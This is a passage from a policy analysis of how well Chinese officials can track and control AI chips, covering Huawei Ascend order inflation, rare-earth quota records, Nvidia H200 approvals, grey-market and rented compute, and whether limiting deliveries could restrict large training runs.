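The 2/9 comes from having three identical buyers. The orders have stopped growing, but they still don't reveal need, because the formula doesn't include the 100 chips that each buyer needs.

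Deliveries total 150 in every row. An official who counted them would know how many chips had gone out and who first received them, but not who was still short. Rationing also encourages resale. If A asks for 800 while the others ask for 100 each, A gets 120 and the others get 15 each. A can then sell its spare 20 to B. A now has 100 and B has 35, but the ledger still shows 120 and 15. The sale may even put the chips to better use. Harrison and Kim, in *Plan, Siphoning, and Corruption in the Soviet Command Economy*, found that managers could use corruptly gained resources to produce more real output and come closer to fulfilling their plans.

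Huawei doesn't appear to ration chips in proportion to orders, so a buyer may gain more by ordering early or offering something in return, as DeepSeek reportedly did, than by inflating its order. The example fits SMIC better, because each chip designer there has a reason to overstate how many wafers it needs.

### Quotas and records in rare earths

China's closest precedent for turning quotas into records is its rare-earth industry. Rare earths are 17 metallic elements, several of which go into the strong magnets used in electric cars, wind turbines and weapons. *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026) describes the industry's long consolidation. China began managing production in 2006. By 2021 the industry was organised around six state-backed groups, and since 2024 only two companies have been eligible for quotas. MIIT set the mining quota at 255,000 tonnes for 2023 and 270,000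 for 2024.

For years the quotas had a large gap, because they covered only ore mined in China and left out imports, mostly from Myanmar. Customs figures cited by Sanderson put rare-earth imports at 101,062 tonnes in 2025, down 24 per cent, which implies about 133,000 tonnes in 2024. So in that year the quota could have missed up to

133,000 ÷ (133,000 + 270,000) ≈ 33 per cent

of the material. The real share was probably lower, because the quota counts only the oxide content and the import figure may include other weight. New rules in 2025 brought imports into the quota. A count of Ascends at SMIC has the same weakness if it leaves out dies from Taiwan.

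The reporting rules for rare earths tightened at about the same time. Jackson and Jin, in *China increases scrutiny over rare earth magnets with new tracking system*, cited a source who said Beijing eventually wanted to track the whole production chain and crack down on smuggling, illegal mining and tax evasion. The system covers everything from mining and separation to domestic trade and exports, according to *Rare Earth Product Traceability System Mandated from June 1*. Firms must enter their product flows by the 10th of each month, as RSIS's *China's Governance of Rare Earths and Its Global Implications* explains. Trivium China (2025), a policy research firm, expected these company-level records to make it harder to fudge the numbers.

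The quotas do seem to restrict supply, and Sanderson points to rising Chinese prices since 2025 as a sign that they work. But smuggling has continued. Caixin's *China Steps Up Enforcement of Critical Mineral Export Controls* (2026) reported in late May that China had penalised at least 11 companies that year for illegally exporting restricted rare earths and other critical minerals. According to Morgan Lewis' *Recent China Export Control Actions Signal Active Enforcement for Rare Earths* (2026), the authorities also detained two Japanese nationals in Dalian over alleged smuggling, and the commerce ministry set up a formal way for the public to report violations. The ministry's use of public reports suggests that its own records may miss some shipments.

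We can't tell from eleven penalties how much material escapes the system, and a rise in cases could mean that inspectors have got better at finding violations. Outside production estimates don't answer this either. The US Geological Survey put China's 2025 output at 270,000 tonnes, exactly the 2024 quota, so its estimate may be based on the quota and leave out illegal mining.

Ascends should be easier to track than rare earths. Oxides from legal and illegal mines can end up in the same batch, while every finished Ascend is made by Huawei and has to pass its tests. Ascends also have a single seller from the start, a degree of concentration the rare-earth industry still hasn't reached after two decades. But rare-earth firms are legally required to report their flows every month, and no known public rule requires the same of Huawei. A chipmaker with a target to meet would also be tempted to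 overstate its output, whereas a miner who exceeds a quota wants to understate it.

### Signs of over-ordering and hoarding

The evidence that buyers want Ascends is much stronger than the evidence that they order more than they need. Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China, but Nvidia's H200 supply gap* that the 910C had sold out by late August 2026. Honest orders could explain both the sellout and the long waits for the 950DT just as well as inflated orders could. *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips*, published in The Standard, describes a rush to buy in April. Of these buyers, the rental firms are the most likely to hoard, because they could profit by holding spare chips until rental prices rise, though the article doesn't report that they do.

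Huawei's revenue forecast for 2026 is weak evidence that buyers didn't heavily pad their orders. Huawei based the forecast on orders, and if those had been inflated threefold, the forecast would have been far higher than the revenue its estimated output could bring in. But Huawei may have counted only the orders it thought it could fill, and it made the forecast before the autumn rush.

State operators' tenders are better data than private inquiries because they lead to contracts, but they can still overstate purchases. China Telecom's figure of 5,248 servers is an estimate under a spending cap, and an operator that expects shortages has reason to estimate high. Underused government computing centres also fit Kornai's account of soft budgets, though the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported the underuse without linking it to hoarding.

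The clearest hoarding in the Ascend supply chain was of a component, Korean memory, which buyers rushed to get in December 2024. The rush shows how quickly firms stockpile when they expect to lose supply, but it isn't evidence of rationing by Beijing, because the buyers were preparing for a ban by Washington. The surplus of SMIC's Ascend dies in 2025 may be another case. A designer with priority at a foundry might well take wafers while it could get them, as the theory predicts, but Huawei may also have simply expected to find more memory.

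If buyers were reselling many Ascends, second-hand prices would be useful evidence. Huawei's own prices leave room for a resale premium. Prices for smuggled Nvidia hardware already provide this kind of evidence. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reported that some servers had doubled in price to nearly $1 million after a crackdown on smuggling reduced supply.

### Secrecy from Washington and from Beijing

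American sanctions give Huawei and its customers another reason to hide information. The Information reported, according to Stan, that Huawei told some customers the 960DT would run largely on restricted memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

One smuggling route described in the report exploits American export rules, which ban exports of standalone HBM but classify a package by its processor. One smuggler runs a chip design firm whose processors are too weak to be useful in data centres. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach high-end memory to them, and the packages go to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers carry them into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops there melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with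 the export rules.

The export papers on this route list weak processors and conceal the purpose of the trade. According to a Shenzhen broker, the smuggled memory costs about $4,000 a unit, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. A customer that supplies its own memory for an Ascend order may therefore have an expensive part that it does not want to explain.

Huawei could hide all this from Washington and still report it confidentially to a Chinese ministry, so Beijing's records could become clearer while foreigners learn less. China's rare-earth industry already combines detailed reporting with secrecy. Its companies report to MIIT every month, but the government did not publish the 2025 quotas, and Trivium China notes that the new rules make companies responsible for the security of their data.

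Hiding transactions from Washington can also hide them from Beijing. Memory chips carried in a courier's luggage probably bypass Chinese customs as well as American controls, and a broker who keeps no records for fear of American investigators cannot provide any to Chinese officials. A ministry database linking Huawei's customers to their memory suppliers would also be very useful to anyone drawing up sanctions, so companies might reasonably worry that it would leak and prefer that nobody compile it.

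Soviet ministries also used secrecy to keep information from their own government. Markevich and Gregory describe how ministries tried to give Gosplan only totals instead of plans for individual factories, and argued that sharing basic information with the planning and financial authorities threatened national security. A Chinese company with sensitive customers could make the same argument to MIIT.

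Companies and local governments have reason to hide other information, mainly from Beijing. A company that reports spare chips may fear that officials will favour other buyers in the next allocation, and a city government may not want to admit that the computing centre it paid for is idle. Lifting American sanctions would not change these motives.

### Why deliveries are harder to fake

A ledger that counts deliveries instead of orders can avoid much of the distortion. A buyer may be able to inflate an order without paying anything, but a delivery normally involves a payment, and the buyer can tell whether the machines arrived. Value-added tax provides another check, since a buyer generally needs the seller's invoice to reclaim the tax.

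Soviet experience suggests that buyers are a safeguard against false reporting by suppliers. In *Forging Success*, Harrison (2010) studied managers who reported goods they had never made. They were strongly tempted to do so because missing a month's plan by one percentage point could cost a factory director a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of his basic salary. But industrial buyers needed the goods to meet their own targets and noticed quickly when they did not arrive, so a supplier who lied usually needed the buyer's help. Former Soviet officials and managers said small falsifications were common but large ones were dangerous. Party investigators confirmed 88 cases between 1943 and 1962, although undetected fraud was presumably more common.

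Even large frauds could last for a while when everyone involved benefited. In the late 1950s, the province of Riazan promised huge increases in meat deliveries as part of a national campaign. Officials counted the same meat repeatedly as it moved between provinces and recorded future deliveries as already made. The fraud became a public scandal in January 1961, about two years after the campaign began.

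An Ascend ledger could accidentally count chips twice if it included both Huawei's sales to server makers and the server makers' own sales. A city that wanted to report more domestic computing and a state-funded centre that had to buy Chinese chips might both gain from inventing a delivery, but Huawei's invoices would expose the fraud unless Huawei took part.

Having only one seller makes an audit much easier. If 5 per cent of 1,000 recorded supernodes did not exist, an inspector who visited 60 of them at random would have about a

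1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

chance of finding at least one fake. These visits would not find a supernode that Huawei had left off the list. For that, the auditor would have to start with packages that passed Huawei's final test and look for any that never appeared in a sale, a transfer or the warehouse.

The auditor would also have to want an accurate answer. Harrison found that local Soviet officials often went along with false reports because their careers depended on meeting the plan. Chinese officials responsible for semiconductor self-reliance may likewise prefer high production figures. With a single seller, fewer people would have to agree on a false number, and few outsiders would have independent records to check it against.

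Counting deliveries is therefore accurate enough for a national total, and much more accurate than counting orders, but the acceptable error depends on the purpose. If the ledger omitted 5 per cent of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects for 2026, it would be 75,000 chips short. Industrial planners could tolerate that error, and it would hardly matter to anyone if the missing chips were spread among hundreds of buyers. But if one developer had all of them and they were 950DTs, that developer could perform about 6.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days at 35 per cent utilisation, nearly seven times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

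## Whether imported Nvidia chips are harder to count

A ledger of Ascend deliveries would improve Beijing's view of Chinese AI compute if the Nvidia chips that Ascends replace were harder to count. Some of them are much harder. But Nvidia's computing power reaches Chinese firms through several channels, and H200s that arrive with official approval probably leave a better record than Ascends do. The channels are:

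- H200s that both Washington and Beijing have approved
- workstation and gaming cards that firms buy for AI work
- data-centre chips that firms bought before Washington banned them
- grey-market chips
- chips in foreign data centres that Chinese firms rent

### Approved H200s

Washington decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to selected Chinese customers. Under the conditions described in Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, Washington reviews the buyer, and TSMC has to make the chips, which must pass through the United States for inspection and a 25 per cent duty before going on to China. The manufacturer, the seller and the American government therefore all have records of an approved H200 before any Chinese official needs to count it.

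Beijing began collecting information before any chips shipped. The same article cites a report in The Information that officials from MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked the companies how many H200s they expected to need and what they would use them for. No known public rule requires an Ascend buyer to tell officials either.

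Officials also wanted to link H200 approvals to purchases of Chinese chips. One proposal would have required firms to buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). A month later ZDNet Korea (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government had told the three companies to prepare H200 orders and planned to push them to buy some domestic chips as a condition of approval, but had not decided how many. No final ratio has become public. Officials would have to see each applicant's orders from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese suppliers to enforce a ratio, so approving Nvidia chips could also give them sales data on Ascends.

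By July 2026 the terms were more specific, according to another report by The Information, cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Officials had told firms including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted firms to use Chinese processors first for inference. An approval on these terms records who holds the chips, how many they have and what the chips are for, the same three items a full compute ledger would contain.

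Firms declare what they will use the chips for, but no report describes officials checking this after installation. A firm could switch its H200s from training to inference as easily as it could switch 950DTs. Firms competing for a limited number of approvals also have reason to exaggerate their needs. The number of chips that arrive is harder to misstate, because each one has to clear customs.

### The backlog in Hong Kong

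Very few H200s have come through this channel. In May 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had not shipped any, because the two governments had set contradictory conditions. Washington required Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

Several large internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 H200s each over a few months, one person told Reuters in a report that CNA carried in November. But two people said that about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. An H200 has the same rated processing power as an H100, so the stockpile amounts to 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is about two-thirds of the 880,000 that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's entire 2026 Ascend production.

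The backlog also shows how much a count of imported chips depends on where they are counted. If "several" companies means five, mainland firms had received about 50,000 of roughly 650,000 H200s. A count of H200s sent towards China would then be about thirteen times as high as a count of those that had crossed the mainland border. The difference shouldn't confuse Chinese officials, because it resulted from their own decision.

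Outsiders knew much less, because nobody had published the size of the stockpile before November and it wasn't obvious from Nvidia's accounts. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) says that small H200 shipments to the region brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $15 billion, or about 14 per cent of the $107.6 billion that Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) gives for Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the next quarter. Most of the chips may have arrived after July, Nvidia may not have counted them as sales yet, or intermediaries may have bought them elsewhere. The Reuters report does not say who owns them.

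### Workstation and gaming cards

While the H200s sat in Hong Kong, Chinese firms bought less powerful Nvidia chips. By October 2026, when the Financial Times reported on the trade, they had bought more than 1 million gaming and workstation chips for AI that year, according to 聯合新聞網's *FT：陸企狂訂逾百萬顆NVIDIA遊戲與工作站晶片 補AI晶片缺口*. Most were RTX Pro 6000Ds, RTX Pro 5000s and RTX 5090s. These are worse than an Ascend 910C at most kinds of computation but good enough for simpler work such as prefill.

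In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*. A year later the RTX Pro 6000D was one of the main chips in the buying spree. The regulator may have changed its mind, or firms may have found other ways to buy the chips, but neither explanation is in the published accounts.

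Gaming cards are hard to record because they have many ordinary buyers. An RTX 5090 looks the same to customs whether it is going into a student's computer or a rack of AI servers, and resellers can move it between these uses. Its legal status is also unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs* describes all three models as complying with American export controls, but Stockton (2026), in *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, implies that the RTX 5090 falls under export limits. If Stockton is right, some of the million chips belong to the grey market.

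The RTX Pro 5500, a newer workstation chip, should be easier to follow because large companies are ordering it in bulk. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million at about $11,400 each, and Chinese orders totalled more than 6 million, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. They want the cards mainly for inference. One source said Nvidia had told partners they might get 5 to 10 per cent of what they requested, and another said Nvidia could make no more than 3 million in 2027 for the whole world.

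In November buyers expected even less in the short term. They thought they would get some tens of thousands of cards within four months, or about 1 per cent of their orders, according to a Bloomberg report in The Standard. Stockton adds that buyers expect about 700,000 by the end of 2027. A ledger based on orders would then overstate deliveries by a factor of

6,000,000 ÷ 700,000 ≈ 8.6

These orders are stronger evidence of padding than anything known about Ascend orders. Six million cards is about three times the number of AI accelerators of all brands shipped to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026. Firms may be ordering for several years ahead, but they also have a reason to pad their orders, because they know Nvidia can fill only a small part of each one.

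Officials are asking technology companies whether they really need the RTX Pro 5500, an executive at one of them told the Financial Times. If this questioning becomes an approval process like the one for H200s, purchases through this channel could become much better recorded. Company filings may also help a little. Tansun Technology, a listed fintech and AI-computing company, disclosed in October that it had agreed to buy 20,000 of the cards, though it did not name the seller.

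### Why the counts disagree

IDC, Nvidia and Huawei have given very different accounts of Nvidia's position in China. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, and 572,000 from Huawei. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a podcast interview reported by Tom's Hardware in May that in China "we have now dropped to zero". Nvidia described itself in its annual filing as "effectively foreclosed" from China's market for data-centre computing. In September, Huawei's Xu said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. According to ServerNews, he based this on Huawei's own data, and Huawei admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure.

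All three could be right if they are counting different things.

The first difference is probably what IDC and Nvidia count as an AI chip. Baptista and Pan (2026), in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, say that IDC did not specify which Nvidia products its figure included. If firms bought the million workstation and gaming chips at an even pace over nine or ten months, they bought 600,000 to 670,000 of them by the end of June, almost enough to account for all 678,000 in IDC's figure. Huang was referring to Nvidia's AI accelerators for data centres, and the company's November forecast excluded only data-centre computing revenue from China. Nvidia could therefore sell hundreds of thousands of workstation cards without contradicting either statement. The match could be a coincidence, though, because IDC may not count gaming cards as accelerators.

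Smuggled chips could explain some of the gap. IDC did not say whether it included the B200 and B300, advanced chips that Washington bars from China but smugglers have brought in. Nvidia would not count these as Chinese sales, because it would have sold them to customers elsewhere.

Timing helps to reconcile IDC's count with Huawei's account, since the count ends in June and Xu spoke in September. If Huawei ships the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, it will ship about 930,000 of them in the second half, so it could easily have overtaken Nvidia during the summer.

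Huawei may also have been ahead in revenue before it was ahead in units. It expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026. If half of that came in the first six months, Huawei earned more than Nvidia did on its 678,000 chips as long as Nvidia's average price was below

$6,000,000,000 ÷ 678,000 ≈ $8,850

The RTX 5090 has a list price of $1,999, so this is plausible, although resellers charge much more. The break-even price was probably lower than $8,850, because Huawei scheduled most of its 950PR shipments for the second half.

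This dispute shows more about what outsiders can see than what Beijing can see. Chinese customs should know how many Nvidia chips importers declare, even if IDC and Huawei do not. Outsiders' estimates of Ascends for 2025 also differ, by a factor of four, but Huawei knows how many it has shipped. Nobody has a similar total for Nvidia chips used for AI in China. To get one, officials would have to combine Nvidia's sales records, customs declarations and resellers' records of where some of the gaming cards went, and they would still miss the smuggled chips.

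### Chips bought before the bans

Older Nvidia chips make up a large part of China's stock. IDC's figure for the first half of 2026 was down 44 per cent from a year earlier, so Nvidia shipped about

678,000 ÷ (1 − 0.44) ≈ 1.21 million

accelerators to China in the first half of 2025. That is more than twice what Huawei shipped in the same months of 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market at 55 per cent for the whole of 2025. The investment firm Bernstein put it at 66 per cent for 2024.

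Firms that bought these chips while it was legal had no reason to hide them, so sellers' invoices and customs declarations should cover most of the original purchases. Records are less complete after that, because owners scrap or resell chips, and some state-funded data centres have taken Nvidia hardware out of service without any public account of where it went. Officials would learn more from data centres' current reports, such as Xiamen's daily list of cards by brand and model, than from sales records several years old.

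Age makes both Nvidia and Ascend chips harder to track. An official can learn from the sale of an old Ascend 910B who bought it in 2024, but not who has it now. Age matters more for Nvidia only because more of China's Nvidia stock is old.

### The size of the grey market

Estimates of the grey market depend almost entirely on what IDC included. Reuters' sources said that small quantities of H200s had reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes but gave no number. If IDC's figure of 678,000 for the first half of 2026 includes both smuggled chips and the workstation and gaming cards, only about 8,000 to 78,000 were other Nvidia chips, including any smuggled ones. If IDC left out the gaming cards, the number of smuggled chips could be in the hundreds of thousands. If it left out smuggled chips, its figure sets no limit on their number.

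Prices offer a weak check on how many chips could be imported unnoticed. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. That is 750,000 yuan per chip, including its share of the server. At that price, 50,000 chips would cost 37.5 billion yuan, well above the cap on China Telecom's supernode tender. A trade several times that size would be hard to finance without banks and tax officials noticing. But the calculation uses the H200's peak price, and it doesn't cover newer Blackwell chips, whose servers sold for more than 20 million yuan each.

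### Capacity rented abroad

Wang also made the estimate that about 30 per cent of Chinese firms' AI computing power comes from overseas data centres, and a rough check supports it. The Institute for Progress projected before the new American rules that Chinese firms would have access to about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad at the end of 2026. China's official total of 2,185 EFLOPS in June comes to about 2.2 million H100-equivalents if it uses 16-bit ratings, so the overseas share would be

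1 ÷ (1 + 2.2) ≈ 31 per cent

The two figures are six months apart. If domestic capacity kept growing at 177 per cent a year, it would reach about 3.7 million by December and the overseas share would fall to 21 per cent. Either way, rented chips are a large part of the total, and a count of hardware inside China excludes them. Beijing could ask Tencent or ByteDance what they rent, but no public document shows that it keeps a register of rented chips. When it told firms to keep Nvidia hardware for operations abroad, it pushed those chips into places its own data-centre records don't cover.

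Washington is now building the register that Beijing lacks. The rule that it released on 16 November 2026 took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones. TPP is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 at FP8 that is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the limit is

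12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the licensing threshold at about 750 H100s. At 35 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s would need about 220 days to perform 10²⁵ operations at FP8. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover most rentals used to train very large models, but smaller rentals can continue without a licence.

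The rule is also a reporting system. Exporters have to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control those customers. If the data centre will not disclose this, the exporter has to resolve the problem before selling to it. A centre with chips already installed needs a licence if it later rents more than the limit to Chinese firms. Those already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Malaysia, which hosts many such centres, also plans to make them disclose their chip imports and power use.

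The rules may shrink this channel faster than they produce records of it. Bankers paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre meant to serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. Washington had already been blocking individual deals. Oracle cancelled an agreement under US pressure that was worth about $7 billion and would have given Tencent access to around 100,000 advanced chips in the region, according to a Financial Times report in Exame (2026).

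### Permission and origin

The table rates each channel from the point of view of Chinese officials. Coverage means the share of that channel's chips that a record would include.

| Channel | Coverage | Resolution | Timeliness | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend deliveries | Very good | Fair: model, number and buyer | Good | Fair for officials, poor for outsiders |
| Approved H200s | Very good | Good: model, number, buyer and declared purpose | Good | Good: two governments have records |
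| Workstation and gaming cards | Fair | Poor, except for bulk orders | Fair | Fair at customs, poor after resale |
| Stock from before the bans | Good at purchase, worse each year | Fair: the first buyer | Poor | Fair where data centres report their chips |
| Grey-market chips | Very poor | Very poor | Very poor | Very poor |
| Capacity rented abroad | Poor | Fair if the renter reports it | Poor | Poor: the evidence is abroad |

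The ratings for Ascends depend on Huawei handing over its sales records, whereas officials collected the H200 information themselves, so the comparison favors Ascends. Approved H200s are also the only chips in this comparison that the American and Chinese governments can both count from their own records, which would be valuable if they ever had to verify an agreement.

Beijing's ability to count a chip therefore depends mostly on whether the firm sought official permission to use it, rather than on whether the chip is domestic or foreign. A firm that needs permission to import chips has to tell officials about them, while a firm that smuggles chips has every reason to hide them. Renting capacity abroad was legal before November, but it apparently required no permission from Beijing, so Beijing has little record of it.

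Ascends have the advantage of being domestic. One company makes all of them, and no government forbids Chinese firms to own them, so their owners have less to hide. Replacing a smuggled or rented Nvidia chip with an Ascend would improve Beijing's records, but replacing an approved H200 would probably make them slightly worse.

Chinese firms get most of their Nvidia computing power through the poorly recorded channels. They were on course to rent about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad by the end of 2026, compared with perhaps 50,000 H200s that had arrived with approval. Beijing is partly responsible, because firms that can't get an H200 through customs can pay a grey-market dealer, whose sale will not appear in any ministry's records. They can also queue for the latest Ascends, but some buyers wait more than a year. If Beijing released the chips in Hong Kong to approved buyers, it would know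 who held another 600,000 H100-equivalents and what uses those buyers had declared.

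## Whether control of deliveries gives Beijing control of training

Officials who could influence deliveries would have some power over developers, because developers want more Ascends than Huawei can make. That power is greatest while a developer is still waiting for most of its chips, and it weakens as they arrive. Knowing who holds which chips doesn't stop anyone from training a model with them.

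### Ways to use deliveries as pressure

Officials could refuse an order, delay it, attach conditions to it or send the chips to a rival. There is no public evidence that they have used Ascend deliveries in any of these ways to restrain a developer.

| Method | When it works | When it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The developer has few chips and no other source | It already has enough for the run it plans |
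| Delay | A few months matter, for example during negotiations | Training has begun on chips already delivered |
| Attach conditions | Someone checks how the buyer uses the chips, and the buyer needs more | The buyer has all the chips it wants |
| Favour a rival | The rival can put the chips to good use | The developer has already trained its model |

Refusing part of an order often only delays training, because a developer with fewer chips can run them for longer. Suppose DeepSeek wants to do a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at 35 per cent utilisation, which would take about 103 days. If officials stop deliveries halfway, the 80,000 chips on site would need 207 days. If officials stop after 8,000 chips, the run would take more than five and a half years, and DeepSeek would presumably give up.

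A condition such as using the chips only for inference applies after delivery, so the buyer's main reason to comply is that it wants the next batch. This is a fairly good reason, given Huawei's roadmap. The 960DT has twice the rated speed of the 950DT, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei plans to double performance again with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. A developer that lost access after 2026 would then have chips a quarter as fast as Huawei's newest.

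Giving one firm's chips to a rival changes which firm can train a large model, but not the country's total computing capacity. If officials transferred 50,000 chips from DeepSeek to ByteDance, they might help ByteDance catch up, and both firms might then try to move faster. Beijing could reasonably use such transfers to promote its AI industry, but they would be a poor way to keep a promise to limit training.

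### How many chips a very large run needs

Huawei rates the 950DT at about 10¹⁵ FP8 operations per second. At an assumed 35 per cent utilisation, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips could perform in 90 days

160,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of any model's training compute was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4. Developers outside China may well have passed that since.

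The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the other two.

| Assumption changed | Operations by 160,000 950DTs |
|---|---|
| None (35% utilisation, FP8, 90 days) | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 20% utilisation | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% utilisation | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| FP4 arithmetic at twice the speed | 8.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 30 days | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
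| 180 days | 8.7 × 10²⁶ |

The least and most favourable combinations of these assumptions differ by a factor of 60. The FP4 row is the most doubtful because it uses Huawei's rating, while the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid says the 950DT lacks competitive FP4 speed, and because such a coarse number format makes training difficult. The 16-bit row assumes that the 950DT slows down as much as an H100 does.

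Utilisation could also be lower than 35 per cent. DeepSeek's order would fill about 20 of Huawei's largest supernodes, and Epoch AI points out that even within one supernode, Huawei cannot give every chip a full-speed connection to every other. Data travelling between distant chips must share parts of the network, and processors sit idle until it arrives.

We can also calculate how many 950DTs a run of a given size would need, again for 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation. Two useful reference points come from ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), which cites Epoch AI's estimate that the Chinese models with the most training compute had used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations as of October 2026, and describes draft Chinese export rules with a threshold of 10²⁶.

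| Run | Operations | 950DTs needed | Share of estimated 2026 output of 950DTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 184,000 | 57% |
| Threshold in China's draft export rules | 10²⁶ | 37,000 | 11% |
| Largest Chinese models so far | 2 × 10²⁵ | 7,300 | 2% |
| Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 10²⁵ | 3,700 | 1% |

A developer could not take delivery of 184,000 950DTs unnoticed. They would cost about 118 billion yuan at the operators' price, more than twice the value of China Mobile's contracts. A developer that ran the chips at 50 per cent utilisation for 180 days would need only 64,000, but that is still a fifth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei would have to agree to such an order, and officials who could influence Huawei would have months to object.

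A training run as large as those behind China's biggest models so far would fit on one full Atlas 950 supernode of 8,192 chips. To prevent runs of that size by limiting deliveries, officials would have to stop a large part of Huawei's ordinary business.

### Smaller, pooled and rented runs

Several buyers could combine their chips to train one model. Ten firms with 4,000 950DTs each would have enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations if the chips worked as well together as they would at one site. If slow links between sites halved utilisation, it would take about nineteen such firms. The delivery ledger would list every purchase but wouldn't show that the buyers were cooperating. Pooling is more likely among the data centres of a single company, though, because separate firms would have to trust one another with a valuable model.

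An AI developer can rent chips more easily than it can take delivery of them. If China Mobile's second batch of 52,160 cards consists of Ascend 950DTs, one tenant using all of them for 90 days could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Officials who limited deliveries to AI developers but let telecom operators such as China Mobile buy freely would miss a training run on rented chips.

The food-delivery company Meituan has already trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*. The same number of 950DTs could also perform more than 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If Epoch AI's estimate of the largest Chinese runs covers Meituan's model, the run used at most about a seventh of that. The chips may have been slower, the run shorter or the utilisation lower. An official who knew only how many chips were delivered could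 have greatly overestimated how much compute the training used.

Post-training, the further training that turns a model with general knowledge into one that follows instructions or reasons well, can be done with far fewer chips than the initial training. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that the team used about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The claim comes from the Shenzhen government, which has an interest in promoting a local company. If it is accurate, a team with three of Huawei's 384-chip supernodes could substantially change one of China's largest models, provided it had the model's parameters, and many Chinese developers publish theirs.

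### Chips and methods outside a quota's reach

A quota on new deliveries does not limit the use of chips already installed. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 47,000 910Cs running for 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation. Huawei had made 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, enough in theory for about thirteen such runs, although their owners would first have to bring them together. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* describes a 10,000-chip Ascend cluster in Shenzhen. If the cluster contains 910Cs, in about three months it could perform as many operations as the largest Chinese training runs.

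Software can also increase what a fixed number of chips can do. TecnoAndroid reports that DeepSeek raised the speed at which a 950DT generates text from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens (pieces of words) per second, partly by spreading the model over 64 cards instead of 32. Suppose officials had approved 160,000 chips for inference at the old speed. DeepSeek could then serve the same users with

160,000 ÷ 2.75 ≈ 58,000 chips

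and the other 102,000 could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ training operations in 90 days. This is an upper limit, because the gain applies to decode and not to prefill, and DeepSeek might need the spare chips for new users. But it shows how a delivery that was the right size for inference could leave room for a very large training run.

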